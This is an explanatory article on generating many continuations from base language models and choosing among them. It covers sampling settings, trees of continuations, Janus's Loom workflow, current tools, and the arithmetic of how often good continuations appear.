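# Steering base language models by sampling many continuations and choosing among them

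## Base models, random sampling and the tree of continuations

A base language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and estimates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is. Picking one of these at random, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces a continuation. Because the pick is random, the same opening gives a different continuation each time. A person can therefore steer the text by generating several continuations, keeping one and starting again from the end of it. The person can decide where the text goes at every round without typing anything after the opening. Some writers use this method for fiction, often in Loom, a tree-shaped interface that the pseudonymous researcher Janus built for the purpose.

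A passage that someone picked out of fifty consists entirely of the model's output, but it may be quite unlike what the model usually produces, and a reader who sees only that passage cannot tell how many others were discarded. To understand what a person gains by choosing this way, and how the choice affects the text, one needs to know how the model generates the fifty passages.

### What a base model learns to predict

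Language models operate on tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and academic papers. At each position, the network produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.36 if that probability was 70 percent and about 3.2 if it was 4 percent. The procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make the penalty smaller. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already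 in the text.

A network with only this kind of training is a base model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes its function, roughly, as predicting which tokens are likely to come next, assuming that the whole sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. The truth or usefulness of a continuation affects its probability only so far as documents in that distribution tend to be true or useful. Given the line "Write a poem about rain", a base model may well continue with a second homework assignment, because such lines occur in lists of assignments.

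Even a base model trained on excellent text can produce wrong answers. In *Position*, a paper on how researchers test base models, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out that good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. After the word "Answer:", a base model may therefore faithfully continue with a wrong option and then an explanation of why it is wrong. They found such passages in an open pretraining corpus, including one that demonstrates a common mistake in applying supply and demand.

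A tuned model, such as a chat assistant, starts out as a base model. Developers train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, and then usually on pairs of responses in which people or another model chose the better one. This training doesn't change the model's architecture. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a model that has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its extra training on human data. After tuning, the most plausible text to follow a user's question is a helpful reply, because a helpful reply always followed one in the new training data. Tuning also tends to make the continuations less varied, so someone who samples many of them has less to choose from.

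The distinction between base and tuned models is less clear than it was in the days of GPT-3. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining, in which the model still learns to predict tokens but from more specialised text. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), that text often includes material formatted as instructions. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists several current coding models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, that were midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens, much of it from records of software agents at work. Pretraining data from the web may also now contain the output of other language models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared base and tuned models and could not rule this out for newer base models such as Llama, though it treated OpenAI's older davinci-002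 as relatively clean. A 2021 finding about the GPT-3 base model may therefore not hold for a base model from 2026.

### Drawing one token at a time

A base model generates text by repeating its prediction step. The model takes in text and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. It continues until it draws a token that marks the end of a document or the text reaches a length limit.

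One reason to draw at random is that searching for the most probable text can lead to endless repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compares the two approaches on GPT-2 Large, an early base model with 762 million parameters, using an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for a continuation with high overall probability, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Unrestricted random sampling produced incoherent sentences about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together come up too often. The model then has to continue from each bad draw, which makes further bad draws more likely.

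In practice, people adjust the probabilities before each draw in two ways. With a *temperature* of T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing; lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more equal. *Truncation* removes the unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Min-p, from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the largest one.

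Suppose a vocabulary had only four tokens, and a model gave them the following probabilities after the words "She opened the". The starting probabilities are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Next token | Unadjusted (temperature 1) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p of 0.95 | Min-p of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 70% | 92% | 48% | 73% | 78% |
| letter | 20% | 7% | 26% | 21% | 22% |
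| window | 6% | 1% | 14% | 6% | removed |
| piano | 4% | under 1% | 12% | removed | removed |

"Door" and "letter" together reach only 90 percent, so top-p also keeps "window". Min-p drops "window" because it falls just short of the threshold, which is a tenth of 70 percent, or 7 percent. The difference between temperature and truncation matters a lot when choosing among many continuations. Temperature changes the odds but leaves every continuation possible, while truncation removes some entirely, so "piano" will never appear however many times the model is rerun.

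How many tokens top-p or min-p removes depends on how many ways the text could plausibly continue. Nguyen and colleagues give probabilities for two prompts. In a definition of a rainbow that breaks off before the word "light", "light" has a probability of 98.3 percent. Raising the temperature to 3 lowers this to 34.4 percent and raises "water" and "sunshine" to about 3 percent each. Top-p keeps those two words, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight". The other prompt is a fight scene that breaks off at "The battle that ensued", where the story could go many ways, and both methods keep all six of the tokens listed.

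Nguyen and colleagues also claimed that min-p produces better and more diverse text than the older methods, but later work casts doubt on this. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the original human ratings and found that min-p came out ahead in one of twelve comparisons after correction for the number of tests. They then tested base and tuned versions of nine models on school mathematics problems, and min-p's advantage largely disappeared when every method got the same number of settings to try. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, reached a compatible result with thirteen tuned models. Truncation restored accuracy where a high temperature had severely reduced it. In the models that kept their accuracy, it made no measurable improvement at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, which are close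 to most systems' defaults. These results suggest that the exact cutoff matters little at ordinary temperatures. But La Rosa tested no base models and no open-ended writing, and people steering a base model through a story still choose the cutoff largely by trial and taste.

Some programs apply temperature before the top-p or min-p cut and others apply it after, and La Rosa notes that the order changes the result. In the example above, min-p followed by a temperature of 2 leaves "door" at 65 percent and "letter" at 35. Applying the temperature first lowers the top token's probability, so the min-p threshold drops to just under 5 percent and all four tokens stay in. The same two settings can therefore give a wider tree in one program than in another.

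### The tree of continuations

Two runs on the same text soon diverge. With the unadjusted probabilities in the table, the chance that two independent draws give the same token is 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.06² + 0.04², or about 54 percent. If each of ten consecutive steps had that chance of agreement, two runs would agree on all ten about once in 500 attempts. After the first disagreement, the model is continuing two different texts, so every later probability can differ.

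Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, proposed keeping the diverging continuations and continuing each of them in turn. This produces a tree, which they call a multiverse. For example, three runs from "She opened the" might continue with "door and let the dog out", "door, though she knew who was there" and "letter with a bread knife". The opening is the root of the tree, and each stretch of text after it is a node attached to the stretch before. A branch point is a place where more than one continuation follows. This tree has one at the root, where "door" and "letter" separate, and another just after "door". A branch is a complete path from the opening to an end, so this tree has three branches. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

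The full tree is too large for anyone to see. A vocabulary of four tokens gives just over a million paths after ten steps, and a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion after two. Most of these paths have negligible probability. A person works with only the few branches the program has generated so far, and another round of sampling would have produced different ones.

A classroom exercise in *Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) shows how much can depend on a single branch point. Students play a short game of twenty questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a tuned model, though the sampling works the same way. In the published run, the model had already answered that its object was man-made. It then answered yes when asked whether the object was relatively small, and the game ended at a lamp. The player went back to that question and resampled the answer sixteen times from the same history,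 getting fourteen yeses and two noes. When the player continued from a no, the model answered that the object was movable, carried people and had four wheels, and the game ended at a car.

Returning to an earlier point is easy because only the text has to be restored. The model keeps no memory of the game between calls, as Tufino explains, so the surrounding program stores the text and resends it each time. Anyone with a saved text can therefore return to that point a week later and sample again. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) similarly observes that a user can rewind a conversation and run it differently without destroying the branches already visited.

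### Two kinds of uncertainty

Reynolds and McDonell argue that the branches of the tree can differ in the situation they assume as well as in what happens next. A text never describes its situation completely, so several situations fit the words so far, and each of them has several possible futures. They call the range of situations *interpretational multiplicity* and the range of futures *dynamic multiplicity*. In a story, whether the mysterious mentor is good or evil is interpretational, because it is already true one way or the other and the text hasn't settled which. Whether the hero will find a way out of trouble is dynamic.

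In a game of twenty questions, a human player fixes an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model does not. If a user asks the model to reveal its object at the end, then regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. Behind those answers was a set of objects not yet ruled out, rather than a single chosen object. This claim is about the model's behaviour and holds whatever the mechanism; Shanahan and colleagues do not claim that the network holds an explicit list of candidates.

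The model's output is a single list of probabilities that mixes uncertainty about what is already true in the story with uncertainty about what happens next. Suppose a text leaves a 30 percent chance that the mentor is a traitor, and that a traitor would betray the hero in the next scene half the time. Then about 15 percent of the continuations contain a betrayal. A person who keeps one of those chooses the betrayal and also makes it true that the mentor was a traitor all along, including in the chapters already written. Keeping a scene without a betrayal lowers the chance that the mentor is a traitor from 30 percent to about 18, even if the scene never mentions the mentor's loyalty and the person chose it only for its prose.

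## The working loop of generating, comparing and choosing

A person who steers a whole story by selection makes dozens or hundreds of such choices. Janus described this routine in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay that proposes using base models to extend a researcher's thinking, with the researcher doing all the steering. Janus calls it "manual iterative rejection sampling". In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing at random, discarding draws that fail some test and keeping one that passes. Here a person applies the test by reading, and each accepted passage is added to the text that the model continues next.

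Rejection changes which text the writer keeps without changing the model's probabilities. In the four-token example above, "door" follows "She opened the" 70 percent of the time. A writer who rejects every continuation beginning with "door" ends up with "letter" 67 percent of the time, "window" 20 percent and "piano" 13 percent, the same odds relative to one another as before. These percentages are exact only if the writer accepts the first continuation that passes. A writer who generates a fixed number and keeps the favourite is using best-of-N, a slightly different method that favours the better of several acceptable passages.

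### The steps

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Write an opening. A base model continues documents, so the opening should be the start of the kind of document the writer wants, such as a title and a first sentence. Janus puts even technical ideas inside a story, a comment thread, an instruction manual or a collection of quotations.
2. Choose a temperature and a maximum length, and generate N continuations of the same text.
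3. Read them side by side. Many go wrong within the first few words, so this takes less time than the word count suggests.
4. Keep one. If two are promising, keep both and continue each of them separately.
5. Cut the kept continuation at the last point where it is still good.
6. Edit lightly if needed, by changing a word or typing the first half of the next sentence.
7. Generate again from the new end of the text.
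8. If none of the new continuations will do, generate more of them, or go back to an earlier point and try another branch.

Step 5 is easy to skip, but the rest of the text depends on it. A run often stops because it has reached the length limit, so its last sentence may be unfinished or may be taking the text in a dull direction. Whatever the writer leaves in place becomes evidence of what sort of document the model is continuing. *Cyborgism* gives the example of a model that makes a mistake in answering a question. The mistake becomes part of the text and makes further mistakes more likely. A weak sentence in a story has the same effect, since weak sentences tend to occur in documents with other weak sentences.

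Janus doesn't fix N, the number of continuations, in advance, but keeps generating until one is good enough. By Janus's account, N ranges from under five on average to more than a hundred, depending on the situation. In 2023, some participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, worked in a similar way with the OpenAI base model code-davinci-002. One approach was to generate five to ten continuations near the start of a tree, when the direction was still open, and fewer than three once they were a few levels in.

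The writer also decides how far to go before choosing again. Janus picks the next branch point deliberately and usually places it no more than a paragraph away. Short steps give the writer more choices per page, but they take more computing because the program has to send the whole text to the model each time. If a writer extends a 1,500-token text by 300 tokens in one step, the model processes 1,500 tokens of input. In six steps of 50 tokens, it processes 1,500, then 1,550, and so on up to 1,750, for a total of 9,750, not counting discarded alternatives. Some companies that sell access to models now charge less for text the model has already processed, which makes short steps cheaper than they used to be.

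Janus types very little, often just the first half of a sentence or a single word, and steers mostly by choosing among continuations. One reason is that Janus often generates text in styles Janus finds hard to write, so a long typed passage would stand out and pull the text after it towards the style of that passage.

Janus's largest connected tree has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch is about 300 pages, so about 97 percent of the generated text lies off that branch. Janus reuses some of this text by returning to old branches and taking passages from them as openings for new work. A 300-page branch is also far longer than the 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, that GPT-3 could process at once. Near the end of such a branch, the model generates text from only the last few pages and anything the writer has put back into the prompt. The writer therefore has to remember how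 the story began and discard continuations that contradict it.

### An invented session

Suppose a writer wants a short comic mystery and types two sentences: "The letter from the water board came on a Tuesday, addressed to Margaret's late husband. She opened it with a bread knife." The program generates four continuations at a time. The example text is made up, but the failures are typical of base models. The first round might look like this.

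| Continuation | What the writer does with it |
|---|---|
| It said that the account was overdue and gave a number to call. | Discards it, because it is plausible but leads nowhere |
| Discussion questions: 1. Why does Margaret use a bread knife? | Discards it, because the story has turned into a school worksheet |
| Dear Mr Hollis, it began, thank you for your letter of the 9th. He had been dead since the spring. Margaret wept, for she had loved him dearly. | Keeps the first two sentences and cuts the third |
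| Inside was a second envelope, and inside that was a third. | Leaves it in the tree for later |

The writer had not planned for the dead man to have sent a letter, but the letter now gives the story its mystery. Cutting the weeping also matters, because if it stayed in, the next continuations would probably be about grief.

The second round starts from "since the spring". Two of the four continuations bring in a ghost and one ends the story within a paragraph. The last reads: "She put the kettle on and looked for the 9th on the calendar. It was the day her sister had come to stay." The writer keeps it and changes "her sister" to "his sister", which connects the visitor to the dead man.

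The third round goes badly because the sister comes downstairs and confesses in all four continuations. The writer could generate more, but most would probably be confessions too, because the text now has only one suspect. The problem is a sentence the writer has already accepted, so the writer goes back to the word "calendar", cuts everything after it and generates four continuations from there. The writer keeps one that reads, "The square was blank except for a small tick in green ink, and there was no green pen in the house."

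The passage is now six sentences long. The writer typed the first two, and the other four come from three of the sixteen continuations that the program generated. The writer edited only one word, which is no longer in the passage because it was on the abandoned branch with the sister. That branch is still in the tree, so the writer can return to it.

### From retries in AI Dungeon to Loom

Janus arrived at this routine in 2020 while playing AI Dungeon, an online text adventure that was then the only publicly available way to use GPT-3. Players normally type an action and the model narrates the result. Janus soon stopped taking turns and let the model write almost without interruption, stepping in to retry, shorten or edit passages that damaged the characters or the period setting. For the first month or two, the results were chaotic, with historical scenes drifting into surrealism, science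 fiction and psychological horror.

AI Dungeon let players retry, but each retry took about 15 seconds. In *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, Gwern notes that players can erase text and rewind, but see only the current branch. He explains that the game did not show the alternatives because that would mean paying to generate many samples that nobody might read.

Janus found it useful to generate alternative continuations because the first output was typically far worse than what GPT-3 could produce after enough retries, and often more than one was worth continuing. AI Dungeon had no way to store branches, so Janus first saved them in linked Google documents and later pasted them into a tree in a diagramming app. To resume an old branch, Janus had to gather its text from several places and copy it back.

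Janus then built a web app that controlled many AI Dungeon games at once through an automated browser. It showed up to a dozen continuations of the same text side by side and let the user edit the text as one document. The writing improved so much that Janus at times almost believed AI Dungeon had switched to a more powerful model, but it hadn't. After a generated story described a branching "Loom of Time" and Janus got direct access to GPT-3, Janus built Loom, which also saved the tree of continuations automatically.

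This is one person's recollection, and Janus was probably also getting better at writing openings and spotting promising passages. But the model stayed the same while the number of continuations in view went from one to twelve, so selection is a likely cause of much of the improvement.

### What the interface does

Loom has two main views, which Reynolds and McDonell call "read" and "visualize". The read view shows one branch as continuous text, from the opening to the current node. The visualize view shows the tree's nodes and the connections between them. A writer needs both, because a continuation that looks lively next to its alternatives may repeat something from two pages earlier.

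The documentation for *loom*, public code by the GitHub account socketteer, lists commands for nearly every step of the routine. One command generates N children of the current node. Another splits a node where the user clicks, so a writer can cut off the bad end of a continuation without losing it. The user can also save an edited passage as a new sibling, which keeps the original next to it. Bookmarks, chapters and a marker for visited nodes become necessary in a tree of thousands of pages, and loom has all three. It also has a hidden memory, which is text that the program gives the model but leaves out of the visible story. The user can change this text from node to node. In a long story, the user can put an early fact there so that the model still receives it after the page that stated it no longer fits in its context window.

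A writer can also change a single token. In Loom, the user can select a token in the generated text, step through its "counterfactual" alternatives (other tokens that were likely at that position), swap one in and generate from there. This saves many retries when a sentence is good until one wrong word.

*First Cloth* (2026), a record of the first tree made with a tool called coloom, gives the figures for a real branch point. The opening was "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and the model was gpt-4-base. Coloom displays the natural logarithms of token probabilities, which are converted to percentages below.

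| Next token | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| working | −1.88 | 15% |
| and | −2.39 | 9% |
| weaving | −2.88 | 6% |
| the | −3.35 | 4% |
| their | −3.58 | 3% |
| as (not in the displayed list) | −3.78 | 2% |

One continuation began with "working" and became a romance between a woman named Becky and the machine. The other began with "as" and told of a boy whose loom grew into a computer while an old woman became more and more distant. It broke off at the length limit. The five displayed tokens together account for only 36 percent of the probability, and "as" is not among them. A writer who chose only from that list could not have reached the second story, so a short list of alternatives can supplement random sampling but not replace it.

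*First Cloth* also shows why automatic saving is worth having. Two earlier test runs had produced trees, but each new run deleted the previous run's tree. Only a few sentences from them survive, because someone happened to quote them while the tests were running.

Loom's most unusual display is the "block multiverse", a plot of many possible continuations at once. Each candidate for the next token is a block whose height represents its probability, and the candidates for the token after that divide up the height of the block they follow. In the earlier example, the "door" block takes up 70 percent of the plot's height. If "and" has a 30 percent chance of following "door", its block takes up 30 percent of that, or 21 percent of the full height. When the user clicks on "door", its block expands to fill the plot, and "and" takes up 30 percent. This step, called renormalising in Loom, rescales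 the probabilities to treat "door" as certain. The user can then extend the plot from there. The user can also type in the continuation a human author actually wrote, and Loom colours its tokens black to show how much probability the model gave each one.

The plot covers only a short stretch of text, because the number of possible paths multiplies with every token. It helps the user find where a sentence could go in a different direction, but to choose between scenes, the user still has to generate and read them. The user normally decides where to branch, though Reynolds and McDonell also propose adaptive branching, in which the program uses the model's probabilities to choose the branch points.

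Reynolds and McDonell tried their interface on five test users and found that users become passive when generating text is easy and editing it is awkward. The likely reason is that generating takes less effort. If one key press produces a new set of continuations, but fixing a sentence means switching modes and finding the right text box, a user with a nearly good passage will tend to press the key again. Over many rounds, the user ends up approving text instead of shaping it. Five users of an early version are too few to show how common or strong the effect is, and the tool's developers ran the test themselves. But the finding fits Janus's experience with AI Dungeon. Being able to edit the whole text as one document was one of the three things Janus most wanted from a better interface.

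### "Language Ex Machina"

The best-known text that Janus made this way is probably "Language Ex Machina", an essay that code-davinci-002 generated on Loom. Janus started with a heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and the symbol that begins a quotation, then chose among continuations, with occasional small interventions and edits.

The opening is short, but it greatly narrows what the model is likely to write. A heading of that kind followed by a quotation suggests a scholarly essay with an epigraph, and the model produced an epigraph attributed to the novelist William Gibson. The essay then discusses language models as machines that execute ordinary language, compares the random choice of a word to measurement in quantum physics, and retells the story of the Tower of Babel. Towards the end, it discusses its own composition. The style is dense and academic, with quotations credited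 to Kafka, Heidegger, Feynman and others. At least some of the quotations are fabricated, and most of the links don't work.

Janus was selecting for ideas as well as fluent prose. In the introduction to the essay, Janus wrote that the aim was to find a path to certain concepts they already had in mind but had never seen in writing. Janus later wrote about some of these concepts directly. In the discussion below the essay, Janus claimed its content as largely their own, though they had written almost none of the words.

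Several readers told Janus that the essay was one of the most profound things they had ever read. One critic found only platitudes and falsehoods in it, and objected that selection can't find anything of value if the generated text contains none. The objection is sound in general, but it doesn't settle whether this essay has any value. Janus could keep only passages that the model had produced, so the results of choosing depend on how often the model produces something good.

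### Tools and base models in 2026

Several programs support this way of working in 2026, though it is often hard to tell whether they are still maintained. The original Loom remains available. SourcePulse's catalogue entry, *loom by socketteer*, dates it to five years ago and lists 1,347 GitHub stars. Its developer, socketteer, warns that the code is unstable and poorly documented. The instructions cover running Meta's Llama 3 on the user's own computer, so someone must have updated them after that model came out in April 2024.

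A simpler version works inside Obsidian, a note-taking program. According to Ecosyste.ms' *loom(sidian)* page, the user presses a key combination anywhere in a note, and the plugin generates several continuations of the text up to the cursor and adds them to a tree in the sidebar. Its developer designed it for exploring base models. Obsidian Stats lists 5,970 downloads and what appears to be 852 days since the last update, so the plugin is probably no longer maintained.

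*logitloom* (2025) displays the tree of continuations one token at a time and works with both base and tuned models. Branching a tuned model's reply partway through requires a service that lets the user supply the beginning of the reply, which some companies don't allow. *textile*, by the GitHub account deepfates, looks like a handheld game console. The up and down keys move along a branch, and the left and right keys move between alternatives. It generates three continuations at a new node and offers four lengths, from a single word (at most 12 tokens) to a page (at most 900). The sentence setting stops at punctuation and the paragraph setting stops at a blank line, so the writer has much less to cut.

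*textile* also has an automatic mode, in which a model generates the branches, chooses one to continue and repeats the process for up to 25 rounds. This is the extreme case of the passivity that Reynolds and McDonell worried about. It may be useful for seeing where a story could lead, but the text then reflects the model's choices instead of the writer's.

Coloom, the newest of these tools, had its first complete test on 9 June 2026. It labels each node in its tree with whoever produced it, information that a finished text normally loses. In the *First Cloth* tree, a person wrote the opening, gpt-4-base generated the two continuations, and Claude, a tuned model, added a short closing line to one of them.

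Finding a suitable model can be harder than finding a program. Some of the models that deepfates names as examples for *textile*, such as Gemini and Claude, are available to the public only in tuned form. OpenAI gave a limited group of researchers access to the GPT-4 base model but never released it for general use. For most people, the realistic option is a base checkpoint, a downloadable copy of a model's parameters from before tuning. Developers usually mark these by including "Base" in the name or leaving out "Instruct". Loom's instructions use one such checkpoint, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. New base versions continue to appear. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) records the addition of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, from the Chinese company Baidu.

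A model labeled "base" may have learned from more than ordinary documents, since a checkpoint can keep the label after midtraining, which often includes text formatted as instructions. Developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, so a user may have to test the model. One rough test is to enter "Write a poem about rain" with no other text and sample twenty continuations. If nearly all of them are poems, the model has probably seen a lot of instruction data. If they include homework assignments, forum posts and lists of other writing exercises, the model is closer to the kind of base model Janus used.

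## Why good continuations are rare

A writer who steers a base model discards most of what it generates, for five main reasons. Some come from the model's training, and others from how long the passage is or how demanding the writer is. "Good" here means good enough for the person choosing, so the same model can succeed often for one writer and rarely for another.

### The model imitates everything that could follow

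Training makes a base model match the probabilities of the text it learned from, and most of that text isn't especially good. If one in fifty of the stories that begin like Margaret's is worth reading, a model that had learned those stories perfectly would produce one worth reading about once in fifty attempts. *Cyborgism* similarly notes that the most correct answers are a small fraction of the ways a document that starts with a question could continue.

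Real models do worse than this, because training penalizes a model much more for giving too little probability to text people write than for giving some to text they don't. Suppose a model gives 10 percent of its probability to nonsense that never occurs in the training data, and takes it proportionally from everything else. Its penalty rises by only about 0.1, the negative logarithm of 0.9. But if the model gives a probability of one in a million to a passage that does occur, the penalty for that passage is nearly 14.

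Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, describe this as favouring recall over precision. A model has high recall if it gives good text a high probability, and high precision if the text it gives a high probability is good. Precision is what matters to someone reading its samples.

### A vague opening fits many kinds of document

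A two-sentence opening could begin a mystery, a memoir or a reading exercise. The overall success rate is the probability of each kind of document times the success rate within that kind, summed over all kinds. Suppose 30 percent of the continuations of Margaret's opening are comic mysteries, and the writer would accept one in five of those and nothing else. The overall success rate is then 6 percent. Adding a title that raises the share of comic mysteries to 80 percent would raise the success rate to 16 percent, even though the model writes mysteries no better than before.

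The clearest evidence for this comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base model Olmo-3-7B on the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, and it got 42 percent right. When they fixed the first two tokens of every response, the first being a full stop followed by a blank line and the second the word "Okay", it got 78 percent right. A version of the same model got 75 percent after reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with known answers and developers adjust it to make the successful attempts more likely.

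Those two tokens indicate what kind of document is starting, even though they contain no mathematics. In Olmo's midtraining data, "Okay" opens 83 percent of the machine-generated records of step-by-step reasoning. To test whether this explains the effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token midtraining dataset and retrained the model. With "Chicken" as the fixed opening, the new model got 37 percent of problems right, compared with 2 percent for a model trained on the unedited data. On one problem, the model trained on unedited data made up a question about chicken nuggets.

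The position of the word also matters. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of a response gave 69 to 71 percent, while inserting it at any of the next four gave 23 to 30 percent, worse than the 38 percent without it. A likely explanation is that by the third paragraph the text already belongs to another kind of document, and the word interrupts it. This is a reason for a writer to establish the genre in the title or first line.

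On harder problems, a good opening helps less. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. Starting every response with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 percent. The version trained with reinforcement learning reached 19.3 percent, so the opening gave about a third of that improvement.

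### Several requirements have to hold at once

Suppose a writer wants a continuation that fits the period, sounds like the narrator, advances the plot, contradicts nothing and ends at a usable point. If half of all continuations meet each requirement, and the requirements are independent, only one in 32 meets all five. A sixth such requirement would make it one in 64.

Because the rates multiply, a small improvement in each one greatly raises the combined rate. If a better opening raises each of the five rates from 50 to 70 percent, the combined rate goes from 3 to 17 percent. If a writer can fix one of the five faults by changing a word, the model has to avoid only the other four, which doubles the original rate to one in 16. In the invented session, changing "her sister" to "his sister" was such a fix.

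The requirements are rarely independent. Text that sounds like the narrator probably also keeps to the period, since both depend on the model having inferred what kind of book it is continuing. The combined rate is then higher than one in 32, though it can't be higher than the rate for the hardest single requirement. Other requirements conflict. Few continuations both surprise the reader and fit everything that came before, so a writer who wants both may need many more samples than the calculation suggests.

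### One bad token can spoil a long passage

A base model draws its tokens at random, so it occasionally draws an unlikely one that doesn't fit. If each token has a 1 percent chance of spoiling the passage, 61 percent of 50-token passages are unspoiled (0.99⁵⁰), but only 13 percent of 200-token passages are (0.99²⁰⁰). If truncation lowers the risk to 0.2 percent per token, 67 percent of 200-token passages are unspoiled.

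This calculation assumes that every token carries the same risk and that the model can't recover from a bad one. An experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues casts doubt on both assumptions. At each step of solving the AIME problems, they compared the base model's most likely next token with that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. When the two differed, they used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled one from the base model. The base model supplied 96 percent of the tokens, yet accuracy was 18.4 percent, almost as high as the trained model's 19.3 percent.

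These responses averaged 6,217 tokens, about 5,970 of them from the base model. If each of those tokens had a 1 percent chance of ruining the solution, almost no solution would be correct. Even if such errors caused every failure, an 18.4 percent success rate would imply a risk of about one in 3,500 per token. This estimate is rough because the problems vary in difficulty, but it is far below 1 percent. Most of the risk must therefore come from a small share of the tokens. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) similarly cites earlier research on "pivotal tokens", a few choices that largely determine whether an answer is correct.

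There is less evidence on how often base models recover. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite earlier findings that base models already backtrack and check their work. But the base model they tested wrote "Wait", which often introduces a check, only 0.3 times per response, compared with 5.7 times for the trained model. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" in fixed kinds of places more than halved its accuracy, to 4.5 percent, so the word is useful only where there is something to check.

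Correcting a mistake helps less in a story than in a calculation. A mathematical solution with a corrected error still gets full marks, but a reader of a story has already read the clumsy sentence. The 13 percent figure underestimates the chance that a long passage will stay coherent, but it may be closer to the chance that 200 tokens will contain no awkward phrases.

### Mistakes lead to more mistakes

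A weak sentence left in the text makes further weak sentences more likely. *Cyborgism* describes how these errors compound as the text becomes less like anything in the training data. The model then has less to base its predictions on, and it can get stuck in a loop or become incoherent. Good text likewise makes good continuations more likely, which helps the writer.

This also makes mistakes cluster, which changes the calculation for long passages. A hundred passages of 200 tokens, with a 1 percent rate of spoiling tokens, contain about 200 spoiling tokens in all. If these fall independently, only about 13 passages have none. If they fall in just 25 passages, eight in each, the other 75 are clean. So for a given number of mistakes, clustering leaves more passages worth keeping. This helps a writer who chooses among continuations, since a passage with eight faults is no harder to discard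 than a passage with one. It doesn't help someone who lets the model run without choosing, because a run that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong.

### How long a writer can expect to wait

Continuations sampled from the same text with the same settings are independent draws. If a fraction p of them are good, the chance of at least one good one in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the first good one takes 1/p draws on average.

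| Success rate | Average number of draws | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 14 | 59 |
| 1 in 32 | 32 | 22 | 95 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 69 | 299 |

If 5 percent of continuations are good, a writer needs 20 draws on average to get one, but has a 36 percent chance of getting none in 20 draws. A 95 percent chance of at least one good continuation takes 59 draws. Past failures don't make the next draw more likely to succeed, so after 40 bad continuations the writer should still expect to need another 20, assuming the rate really is 5 percent.

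A long run of failures is evidence that good continuations are rare from that point in the text. If 5 percent or more of continuations were good, 59 failures in a row would happen less than once in 20 times. A writer who sees that many failures has good reason to go back to an earlier point or change the opening instead of generating more.

The success rate also varies between branch points, which makes the average wait longer than the average rate suggests. Suppose half of a story's branch points have a rate of 9 percent and the other half 1 percent. The average rate is still 5 percent, but the average wait is about 56 draws, because the difficult points take an average of 100 draws each. A writer can therefore spend most of their time on a few places where the text has become hard to continue well.

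### Early evidence from GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the 1.5-billion-parameter base model GPT-2, reports that getting a good sample took "a few tries". About half the samples were reasonable on topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model did worse on technical and obscure topics. Typical failures included repetition, sudden changes of subject and physically impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

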